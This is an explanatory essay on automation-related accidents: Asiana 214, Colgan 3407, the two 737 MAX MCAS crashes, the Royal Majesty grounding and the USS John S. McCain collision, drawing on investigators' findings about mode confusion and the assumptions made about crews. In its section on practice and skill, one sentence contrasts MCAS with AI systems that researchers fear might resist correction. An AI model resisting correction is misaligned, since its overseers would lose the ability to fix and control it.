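The Boeing 777 from Seoul arrived on a clear day, but the radio glide path for its runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777 and had never flown such an approach in a real one. KQED reported that he told investigators he had been "very concerned" about it, but that everyone else was doing it and he could not say he was unable to. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

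The aircraft was too high as it neared the runway. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. In that mode, the autopilot flies towards the altitude the crew has set, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle to "HOLD", a mode in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the word on the displays.

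All three believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at its approach speed. The 777's autothrottle does engage by itself when the speed falls about eight knots below the reference landing speed, but not when it is in HOLD mode. The crew nearly corrected the problem by accident. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time. The pilots turned off each of them, but never both together. This was a nearly pure case of mode confusion. Cox reports that many of the 777 pilots he and his fellow investigators interviewed also did not know that the autothrottle could go dormant.

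At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at the planned 137 knots and was close to the right path, but its engines were at idle and it was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to give up the approach at that point, but they carried on. Nobody advanced the throttles until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. The NTSB concluded that the pilots realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, so part of the delay came after they had noticed the problem.

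The automatic warnings came too late to help. AIN's *Asiana 214* (2004) reports that a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and that the instructor added thrust four seconds later, just as the stick shaker started. Boeing had designed the alert for cruising flight, when a crew has enough height and time for the engines to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot worried about landing before crash in San Francisco* (2013) reports that the speed had dropped to 103 knots. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway and lost its tail. Three of the 307 people on board died.

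The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the crew mishandled the descent, accidentally switched off speed control, monitored their speed poorly and were late in deciding to climb away. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor, along with the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to AOPA, a pilots' association. He also said automation had made flying safer.

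Skill at flying by hand is hard to separate from the ability to notice a loss of speed. Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed his speed falling if he had flown the 777 by hand more. One reason may be that a pilot who trims the aircraft for its approach speed feels a loss of speed as a growing pull on the control column. This pilot had stopped trimming at 170 knots. If the NTSB is right, practice at flying by hand also trains the sight and touch that monitoring depends on. But the NTSB did not test this, and a pilot who had known what HOLD meant could have saved the aircraft without that practice.

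### A crew near Buffalo that set its own thrust

The pilots of Colgan 3407 controlled the engines themselves, which limits how much automation can explain their failure to notice the falling speed. They were flying a Bombardier Q400, a 74-seat turboprop, at night. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, they lowered the landing gear and reduced thrust to slow down, and the speed kept falling. The aircraft's speed display has a red and black bar that marks the range in which the stick shaker will activate. Albright (2015), a pilot who analyses accidents, writes that the pilots were chatting and missed the bar.

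The autopilot disconnected when the stick shaker started, and the captain had to take over at once. He had more room to recover than the crew at Amsterdam. The pilots had earlier set a switch for icing conditions, which makes the stick shaker activate at a higher speed, and according to Albright, the aircraft was still at least 20 knots above its stalling speed. The captain stalled it by pulling back on the control column. He also overpowered the stick pusher, a device that forces the column forward to lower the nose. The first officer retracted the flaps, which deepened the stall. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

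The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's response to the stick shaker, which it attributed to startle and confusion, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* lists four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor their speed, their breach of the rule against idle conversation during critical parts of a flight, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. The list does not include reliance on automation. Ice had built up on the aircraft, but too little to matter much. Albright writes that both pilots had made long commutes and slept poorly before the flight, and that the board debated fatigue but left it off the list.

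An autopilot may have made the loss of speed slightly less obvious, since a pilot who is not holding the controls cannot feel them change. But these pilots had cut the thrust themselves moments earlier and then failed to watch their speed. Crews can evidently miss a falling speed even when they are not relying on an autothrottle, so automation probably doesn't account for all of the inattention at Amsterdam and San Francisco either. It clearly contributed to those two accidents, though, because the crews falsely believed that the autothrottle was maintaining their speed.

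The captain's pull on the column resembles what the pilot of Air France 447 did a few months later, and it is just as hard to attribute to lost skill. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) examined the captain's failed flight tests and the airline's stall training as well as his actions that night. Given his record, he may never have learned to respond reliably.

### Crews who met the same problems and landed

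Between 1999 and 2008, Boeing received twelve reports of the fault seen at Amsterdam, in which a false height reading put a 737's autothrottle into flare mode. It reviewed two of these cases in 2004, one at 2,100 feet and one at 1,200. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that pilots got enough warning to step in and land safely. Two more Turkish Airlines crews had comparable trouble shortly before the accident, and both landed and flew home.

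These takeovers are the fairest comparison for Flight 1951, because they involved the same kind of failure in the same type of aircraft. Those crews had no more information about the autothrottle from Boeing's manuals than the crew at Amsterdam had. Their advantage was probably that they could see the fault. On a normal approach, an aircraft flies level, which requires thrust, until it meets the glide path from below. If the throttles close during level flight, the levers move and the speed drops when both should hold steady. A pilot can then push the levers forward and switch the autothrottle off without knowing that an altimeter caused the problem. Flight 1951 met the glide path from above, where closed throttles gave no such clue.

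Recoveries like these seem to be common. Dutch airline pilots surveyed for *Automation surprise* (2017) said they encountered unexpected behaviour from automatic systems about three times a year on average. Fewer than one in ten of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The figures depend on what pilots remember and choose to call a surprise, but they suggest that crews usually notice in time.

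Knowing about a fault also makes it easier to notice. Dekker, who had flown the 737 part-time, encountered the Amsterdam failure in a routine simulator session after the accident had made it known. When the thrust levers moved, he immediately looked at the display that shows the modes.

Very little of that knowledge reached other pilots before the accidents. The two Turkish Airlines crews did not report their trouble, because it could not be reproduced on the ground and did not recur on the way back. Investigators found 148 false height readings in the data from the accident aircraft's previous 1,143 flights. Yet none of the 550 reports that the airline's safety department received from its crews in 2008 mentioned the radio altimeters.

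An Asiana instructor had seen the autothrottle stay off several times during his own approaches, and he taught his students about it, including the pilot who later flew Flight 214. The airline never added the problem to its manuals or raised it with Boeing. Its simulator sessions showed the autothrottle engaging by itself at low speed, but not staying off. The Flight 214 pilot had therefore heard about the exception but never seen it happen, and Bainbridge distrusted this kind of teaching.

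## Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed against the pilots

The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco relied on an autothrottle that was no longer holding their speed. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews, by contrast, were flying by hand soon after take-off when software that Boeing had left out of their manuals began to push the nose down. It pushed the nose down again after they corrected it. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

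### How MCAS worked

A 737 pilot controls pitch in two ways. The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces along the back edge of the tailplane, or horizontal stabiliser. Trimming tilts the whole stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. Pilots normally trim with electric thumb switches on the control wheel. They can also turn a trim wheel by hand, and two cutout switches let them disconnect the electric trim motor if it malfunctions. If the stabiliser tilts too far in the nose-down direction, a pilot may not be strong enough to hold the nose up with the column.

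The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found during preliminary design that the new engines and housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, according to the NTSB's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser to bring the nose down. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* explains that MCAS made the MAX behave like its predecessor, which limited the training pilots needed to move between the two.

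In its original form, MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. If the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to ten seconds, and tilted it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Repeating the movement makes sense in a real approach to a stall, where the angle of attack falls as the nose drops. But a broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

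Boeing first designed the MCAS software for moderately high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The tailplane has to tilt further at low speed to have the same effect, so the revision let the software tilt it further. Pilots then reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing left its risk rating unchanged.

Boeing's computer-based course for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover MCAS, according to SKYbrary's summary of the Ethiopian investigation, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS.

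### Two Lion Air crews and the same faulty sensor

The Lion Air aircraft had a faulty, recently installed angle-of-attack sensor, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. The sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side.

A different crew flew the aircraft the day before the accident. The captain's stick shaker started during take-off and continued for the entire flight, and his speed and altitude displays read lower than the first officer's. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS ran for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS ran again. After several rounds, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain moved the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately,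 so he cut the power again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

This crew did not know that MCAS existed, but they took over successfully because they saw what the trim was doing and had a switch that stopped it. The captain also restored the power briefly and confirmed that the electric trim was moving the stabiliser.

Little of this knowledge reached the next crew. The captain told an engineer about a warning light and the speed and altitude readings that disagreed. But KNKT found that the written defect entry was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault.

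The next morning, the stick shaker started again during take-off. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. Once the flaps were in, MCAS ran for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose up, but five seconds later MCAS ran again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, although they had no way of knowing that it would. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again.

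Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew trimmed against it every time but did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The recorded movements show that the electric trim was still connected, so the crew never used the switches that had saved the previous flight.

The Indonesian investigators attributed the accident to nine contributing factors, not just the software, according to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*. They found that maintenance problems and pilot errors had added to the shortcomings in design and certification, according to Creedy (2019) in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

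### An Ethiopian crew that knew about the problem

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and a day later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. Both Boeing and the FAA warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the trim system repeatedly push the nose down, and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Boeing did not mention in the bulletin that this nose-down trim could happen only with the flaps retracted.

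Flight 302 took off four months later. Its captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The timings below come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB).

At 05:38:44 UTC, just after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor began to climb. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his displays understated the plane's speed and altitude. American and French investigators think a bird broke the sensor, but the Ethiopian report suggests a defect.

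The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet. The autopilot was also using the false data, so it lowered the nose to gain speed that the aircraft did not need. Because of the same data, the autothrottle left the engines at take-off thrust. The crew retracted the flaps. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, and MCAS activated four seconds later.

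MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. Lower values mean more nose-down trim, and the crew had taken off at 5.6. The captain pulled on the column with around 90 pounds of force, but the stabiliser kept moving. He then trimmed nose-up for only two seconds. MCAS ran a second time, and he trimmed nose-up for nine seconds. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They disconnected the electric trim at about 05:40:38, and the next MCAS command had no effect.

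The crew had identified the right switches within 40 seconds, but they used them too early. The stabiliser was at 2.3 units, so the aircraft was still badly out of trim. SKYbrary reports that the captain had trimmed for nine seconds, starting from 0.4 units. At that rate, he needed about eleven more seconds to return the stabiliser to where it was before MCAS first moved it. Boeing's bulletin warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless pilots countered its movements completely and then moved the switches. But a pilot reading it might not have realised how important it was to finish trimming before using the switches.

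For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots. At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not, offered to try trimming manually, and reported a few seconds later that manual trim did not work either.

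Air loads on the tail had made the trim wheel too hard to turn. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French BEA's page with its comments on the Ethiopian report, attributes this to excessive speed and too little electric trim. According to SKYbrary, the Ethiopian investigators accepted that trimming by hand would have taken too much force and time. The Lion Air crew who landed safely had managed to trim by hand. They countered several MCAS movements before cutting power to the trim motor, which probably left a much lighter load on the wheel.

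At 05:43:08 the captain said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. With the power back on, the crew tried the autopilot again and trimmed the nose up twice, very briefly. At 05:43:21 MCAS ran for five seconds and moved the stabiliser to 1.0 units. The aircraft dived, reached 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees down, and hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The day before the first crash, the Lion Air captain had also switched the power back on, but he had time to switch it off again.

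### The response that Boeing assumed

Before regulators certify an airliner, the manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and rates how serious each failure would be. A more serious rating brings stricter requirements for design, procedures and training. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Airbus had given the same rating to the airspeed failure that later occurred on Air France 447.

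According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in its rating that pilots would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. It also assumed that they could counter the movement by using the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim away the extra force. Boeing expected that if the movement kept returning, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes the cutout switches.

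FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so engineers did not have to treat such forces as prolonged. The Ethiopian crew, however, held against heavy forces for more than three minutes.

Boeing tested the failure with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column grow heavier and watch the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a broken sensor, so the stick shaker did not activate and the pilots saw no messages about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. On the real flights these warnings began at take-off. The Ethiopian crew had been dealing with some of them for 76 seconds when MCAS first ran.

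The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared the accidents with Air France 447, where cockpit messages did not lead the crew to the right procedure. A broken sensor on the MAX sent bad data to several connected systems, and each raised its own alarm. The pilots had to work out which alarm to act on first.

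The three crews responded differently from one another, and the NTSB found that none of their responses, including that of the crew that landed, matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they undermine a safety case that depended on crews responding immediately and correctly every time.

Regulators had known for years that this part of their method was weak. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and described the qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". The NTSB asked the FAA to develop such methods with experts in human performance and to require manufacturers to use them. It also wanted manufacturers to recheck the same assumptions on other American airliners, since Boeing said it used them across all its models.

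Pilots had to stop MCAS when it went wrong, which is the kind of leftover task Bainbridge had described. Boeing had not told them about MCAS before the first crash.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian pilots

The Ethiopian report, published in December 2022, gives the software's nose-down commands as the probable cause. All ten of its contributing factors concern Boeing's design, safety analysis, training or communication. The NTSB and the BEA agreed with the report about MCAS but said it neglected the crew's role. When Ethiopia published the report without their final comments, both agencies released them separately.

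The BEA concentrated on the period before MCAS activated. The memorised drill for a stick shaker begins with disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. The drill for a warning that the speed readings disagree begins the same way, and the pilots then set a specified pitch and thrust. The crew lowered the nose a little but left the autothrottle on, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. Neither pilot mentioned the disagreeing speeds, so the BEA thinks they probably never saw the warning messages. They did not reduce thrust even when the overspeed warning sounded.

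The BEA also criticised how little the captain used the electric trim. Crews who later flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to trim until the column became light. But they knew what the session was about, and it could not have frightened them as a real emergency would. The BEA thought the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, possibly because he had little experience.

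The NTSB went further and said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. It wanted the report to list the crew's inadequate trimming and thrust control as a cause, and the airline's failure to prepare them as a contributing factor. Ethiopian Airlines had sent out Boeing's bulletin only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had understood it. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the FAA and NTSB, told the Seattle Times it was "stunning" that the airline had done nothing more.

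Others reject this emphasis. "An airplane should not fall out of the sky because one sensor fails," said Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on Flight 302. He argued that the procedures were so complicated that any crew would get something wrong, and investigators would then blame the crew. Ralph Nader, the consumer activist, whose great-niece also died, pointed to the stress and the competing alarms. The stick shaker warned the pilots that they were too slow, a loud clacking that they were too fast, and a recorded voice that they were sinking. A crew that believed the stick shaker might well have been reluctant to reduce thrust.

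Boeing accepted sole liability for the accident in a 2021 civil settlement and agreed that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. AviationPros describes this as a legal fiction that allowed the parties to settle, and the settlement is weak evidence about what the crew could have done.

Some of the investigating agencies have more at stake in the dispute than others. Ethiopia owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing built the aircraft. The BEA has less obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main competitor is based in France, so its agreement with the NTSB carries some weight. Its criticism is also credible because much of it concerns ordinary drills that the crew had to know whether or not MCAS existed. If the crew had reduced thrust, the trim wheel would have been easier to turn.

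The Ethiopian pilots made serious mistakes, but that does not make the design acceptable. An airliner has to be safe with the crews who actually fly it, including a nervous captain and a first officer with 361 flight hours. The software turned the pilots' mistakes into a crash. A better crew might have saved Flight 302, but Boeing had assumed in its safety case that an ordinary crew would succeed.

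### Why practice alone would not have solved it

Skill decay explains much less here than it might seem to. In Bainbridge's account, a machine stops working and someone who is out of practice has to take over. MCAS, by contrast, could act only while the pilots were already flying by hand, and it undid their corrections. It followed a fixed rule and had no aim of keeping control, unlike the AI systems that some researchers fear might resist correction.

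All three crews noticed that something was wrong, because the column was shaking and the nose kept dropping. Finding the cause was much harder, because the Lion Air crews had never heard of MCAS, the system responsible. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the fault and found the right switches, but by the time they tried the trim wheel they could not turn it. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but pilots would not have learned this from more hours of manual flying.

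The captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot suggest some reliance on automation, though the airline's training manual advised pilots to use automatic flight as much as possible to reduce their workload in an emergency. He had done well in recent simulator checks and had flown 266 hours in the previous ninety days. The first officer had qualified on the 737 only three months earlier, which left little time for his skills to fade. He may never have learned to manage several failures at once, which would be a problem of training and experience more than disuse.

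Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In October 2019 Boeing described a redesigned MCAS that activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always override it with the control column. A crew can now keep control of the aircraft without first working out what has gone wrong.

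Boeing updated the manuals as well, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. Ethiopian investigators had asked for sessions that realistically reproduced a failed angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots still need that practice because a broken sensor can set off a false stick shaker and corrupt the speed display even when MCAS does not activate. The NTSB wanted cockpit systems on all airliners to show the crew which action to take first during such failures.

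## Two ships whose crews misread their navigation and steering systems

In June 1995, a loose cable on the cruise ship Royal Majesty set off only one second of chirping, whereas one broken sensor on the 737 MAX set off more warnings than the pilots could sort out. The ship's officers sailed on for more than thirty hours without knowing they were off course, then ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts. No one was injured. In August 2017, near Singapore, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain thought their steering had failed when it was working normally but being controlled from the next seat. The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

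### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, around noon on 9 June, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's autopilot could follow a stored route and correct for wind and current. It relied on a GPS receiver for the ship's position. A map on the radar screen showed the ship moving along its route.

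The receiver's antenna cable lay across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, and the crew had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable began to separate from its connector. The signal came back briefly, then stopped for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known point and the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot followed these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. A wind of about 16 knots from the east-northeast was pushing the ship towards the shoals. An average drift of only half a knot would account for the eventual error of 17 nautical miles.

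The NTSB wrote that the crew missed the problem for more than 34 hours, about the length of the whole voyage. According to the ship's automatic log, the last satellite position came about 33 hours before the grounding.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high, in letters much smaller than the position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers normally sat. It had a switch for an external alarm, but whoever installed the bridge equipment had not connected one.

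The autopilot could have caught the change too, because the receiver marked its data as invalid. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check for this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting, not to send dead-reckoned positions labelled as GPS. The industry's standard for such messages had no code for a receiver that switched to dead reckoning.

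As a remaining safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check normally used a satellite position, but with the cable loose, the receiver was also estimating its position from the same compass and speed readings. The two estimates therefore agreed however far the ship drifted.

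The officers had handled GPS trouble before. Occasionally something disrupted the satellite signal and the radar map jumped about, which they called chopping. The position alarm usually sounded too. They had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to a plain compass course before silencing the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot would accept the bad positions. These were competent takeovers, but they taught the officers to expect a loud alarm and a jumping map whenever GPS went wrong. The small codes had also appeared during chopping, so the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry, meaning that the crew had stopped reading the main indicator and waited for the alarm that backed it up.

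### The buoys and lights off Nantucket

The officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied it from the GPS receiver, so the marks were bound to agree with the radar map and could not serve as a check on the automation. They apparently read the coordinates from the same small screen that displayed the warning codes, and none of them noticed the codes.

The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. The navigator expected Loran-C and GPS to agree within a mile even near Bermuda, so a comparison would probably have exposed the error by the first evening. The chief officer testified that he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship must have been more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody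 was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

The captain was attentive and repeatedly asked the chief officer about the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, the marked routes that keep ships clear of the shoals. At about 18:45 a target appeared on the radar where and when the chief officer expected the buoy. It passed a mile and a half away, but he could not see it because of glare from the setting sun. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The chief officer told the captain that they had passed the entrance buoy, but not that he had identified it only by radar.

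That coincidence might have fooled many careful officers, but what happened on the next watch is harder to excuse. The second officer took over at 20:00 and shortened the range of the one radar in use from twelve miles to six, which kept Nantucket off the screen. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and he acknowledged each report but did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that are generally too far away to see from the traffic lanes.

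At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave the ship's position, because large cruise ships did not usually come there. Nobody on the Royal Majesty is known to have acted on the call. The position was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so the call would have helped only someone who already doubted the map. The NTSB thought the lack of action reasonable because of this distance and because the call did not sound urgent.

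The second officer never saw the second buoy in the traffic lanes, but when the captain asked about it, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The captain came to the bridge, saw that both the chart and the map showed the ship on its route, and left at about 22:10. A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer took no action.

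At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply, and the captain ran to the bridge. He turned on the second radar, set it to twelve miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal before the helmsman could respond. The crew had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of three metres, it could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes earlier. Repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

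### Trust without much loss of skill

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automatic system as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. It wrote that the officers were effectively "sailing the map display". STN Atlas had warned in its manual that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest". It also suggested that a later version should supervise the navigation automatically, which would still leave Bainbridge's question of who notices when the supervising machine fails.

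This accident shows little sign of deskilling. All four officers had served on ships without an integrated bridge, and they knew how to compare two receivers or look up a flashing light on a chart, which are basic seamanship. The second officer had been a licensed officer at sea for eleven years and had joined the Royal Majesty less than six weeks before the accident, too recently for those skills to have faded.

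The officers had lost the habit of checking the ship's position against a second source. GPS had worked well for about three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have come to see a second source as unnecessary. The second officer had learned bridge work from two of his colleagues and perhaps picked up their complacency. But his false report to the captain was his own failing, and a dull evening on watch does not excuse it.

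The NTSB thought the ship probably would not have run aground if its builders had properly adapted the automation to the people using it. It recommended that autopilots compare positions from independent receivers, and that important alarms continue until someone silences them. It also recommended that manufacturers and installers analyze in advance how each part could fail and what would happen as a result, as aerospace designers usually do. Such an analysis would probably have found the loose-cable problem before any ship sailed with it.

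### How the McCain's crew lost track of the steering

The John S. McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017, in one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world, and was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC. The helmsman controlled both steering and speed at a console with touch screens and a conventional wheel. A second station, the lee helm, was next to him. The software could transfer control of the steering or the throttles from one station to another.

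The steering was in backup manual mode, which allowed another station to take over the steering without any action by the helmsman. The NTSB counted this among the contributing causes, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*. gCaptain describes the bridge system as poorly understood and reports that sailors had made do with its flaws for years without a major incident.

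According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw at 05:19 that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and pass the throttles to the lee helm. During the change, someone moved the steering to the lee helm as well. This was probably done by accident at the lee helm itself, according to the findings listed in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

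Nobody on the bridge realised that control of the steering had moved to another station. The transfer also returned the rudder to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to turn left. His wheel had no effect, so it seemed to him that the ship had lost steering, and he reported this.

The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and later to 5. The McCain had separate throttles for its left and right propeller shafts. Sailors could "gang" them so that one command changed both, but they were not ganged at this point, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further left. No one was checking how the lee helmsman carried out the orders.

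Sailors in aft steering, a backup control station, then tried to help. They took control twice, according to Soule. One of those times, the helmsman there didn't first check his console's rudder setting, which was 33 degrees to the left. The rudders swung left and tightened the turn just as the bridge crew was trying to reverse it.

About three minutes after the helmsman reported the loss of steering, the crew had control of the rudder from aft steering and had matched the speeds of the two shafts, but it was too late to avoid a collision. At about 05:24 the McCain crossed in front of the Alnic MC, whose bow tore a hole 28 feet wide in the McCain's side. All ten sailors who died were in a sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded in less than a minute. Another 48 sailors were injured.

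The blogger tomw (2019) describes an emergency override, which the crew called the "big red button", meant to give them manual control if the computers malfunctioned. Nobody pressed it, although PassageMaker lists an NTSB finding that doing so would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision.

### Training, sleep and the touch screens

The Navy and the NTSB largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about the main cause. The Navy concluded that the collision resulted mainly from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). It faulted the captain for rejecting advice to bring a larger, more specialised team to the bridge before entering the strait. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*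 gave the Navy's poor oversight of the ship as the probable cause.

Much of the Navy's own evidence supports the NTSB. Nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. Several of the sailors who controlled the steering were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a significantly different steering system. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

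The ship's written instructions left out the steps for transferring control between stations, so it is hard to blame the sailors for getting that procedure wrong. The Navy's criticism does hold for some simpler duties. For example, the crew should have warned nearby ships by radio that their own ship had lost steering, which did not require understanding the touch screens.

Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reports that the lee helmsman had not slept the night before. The NTSB found that he and others on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and that this affected their situation awareness and their response. Nobody can say how sailors with the same training would have performed if they had been well rested.

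The NTSB also concluded that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. According to Professional Mariner, Singapore's investigators gave a similar account of the crew's errors, attributing the turn to a series of missteps that left the crew confused about which station controlled the steering, and to the accidental slowing of only the left propeller.

### The return to physical throttles

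In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical bridge controls. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ship programmes, said the touch-screen controls had become "overly complex" and were an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He said shipbuilders had a lot of say in bridge design because no particular Navy specification governed it.

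With physical throttles, an operator can see and feel when one lever is forward and the other is back, and an officer standing behind can see it too. Task & Purpose quotes the NTSB's view that such controls give "immediate and tactile feedback". Physical throttles would probably have shortened the 68 seconds during which the McCain's propellers worked against each other.

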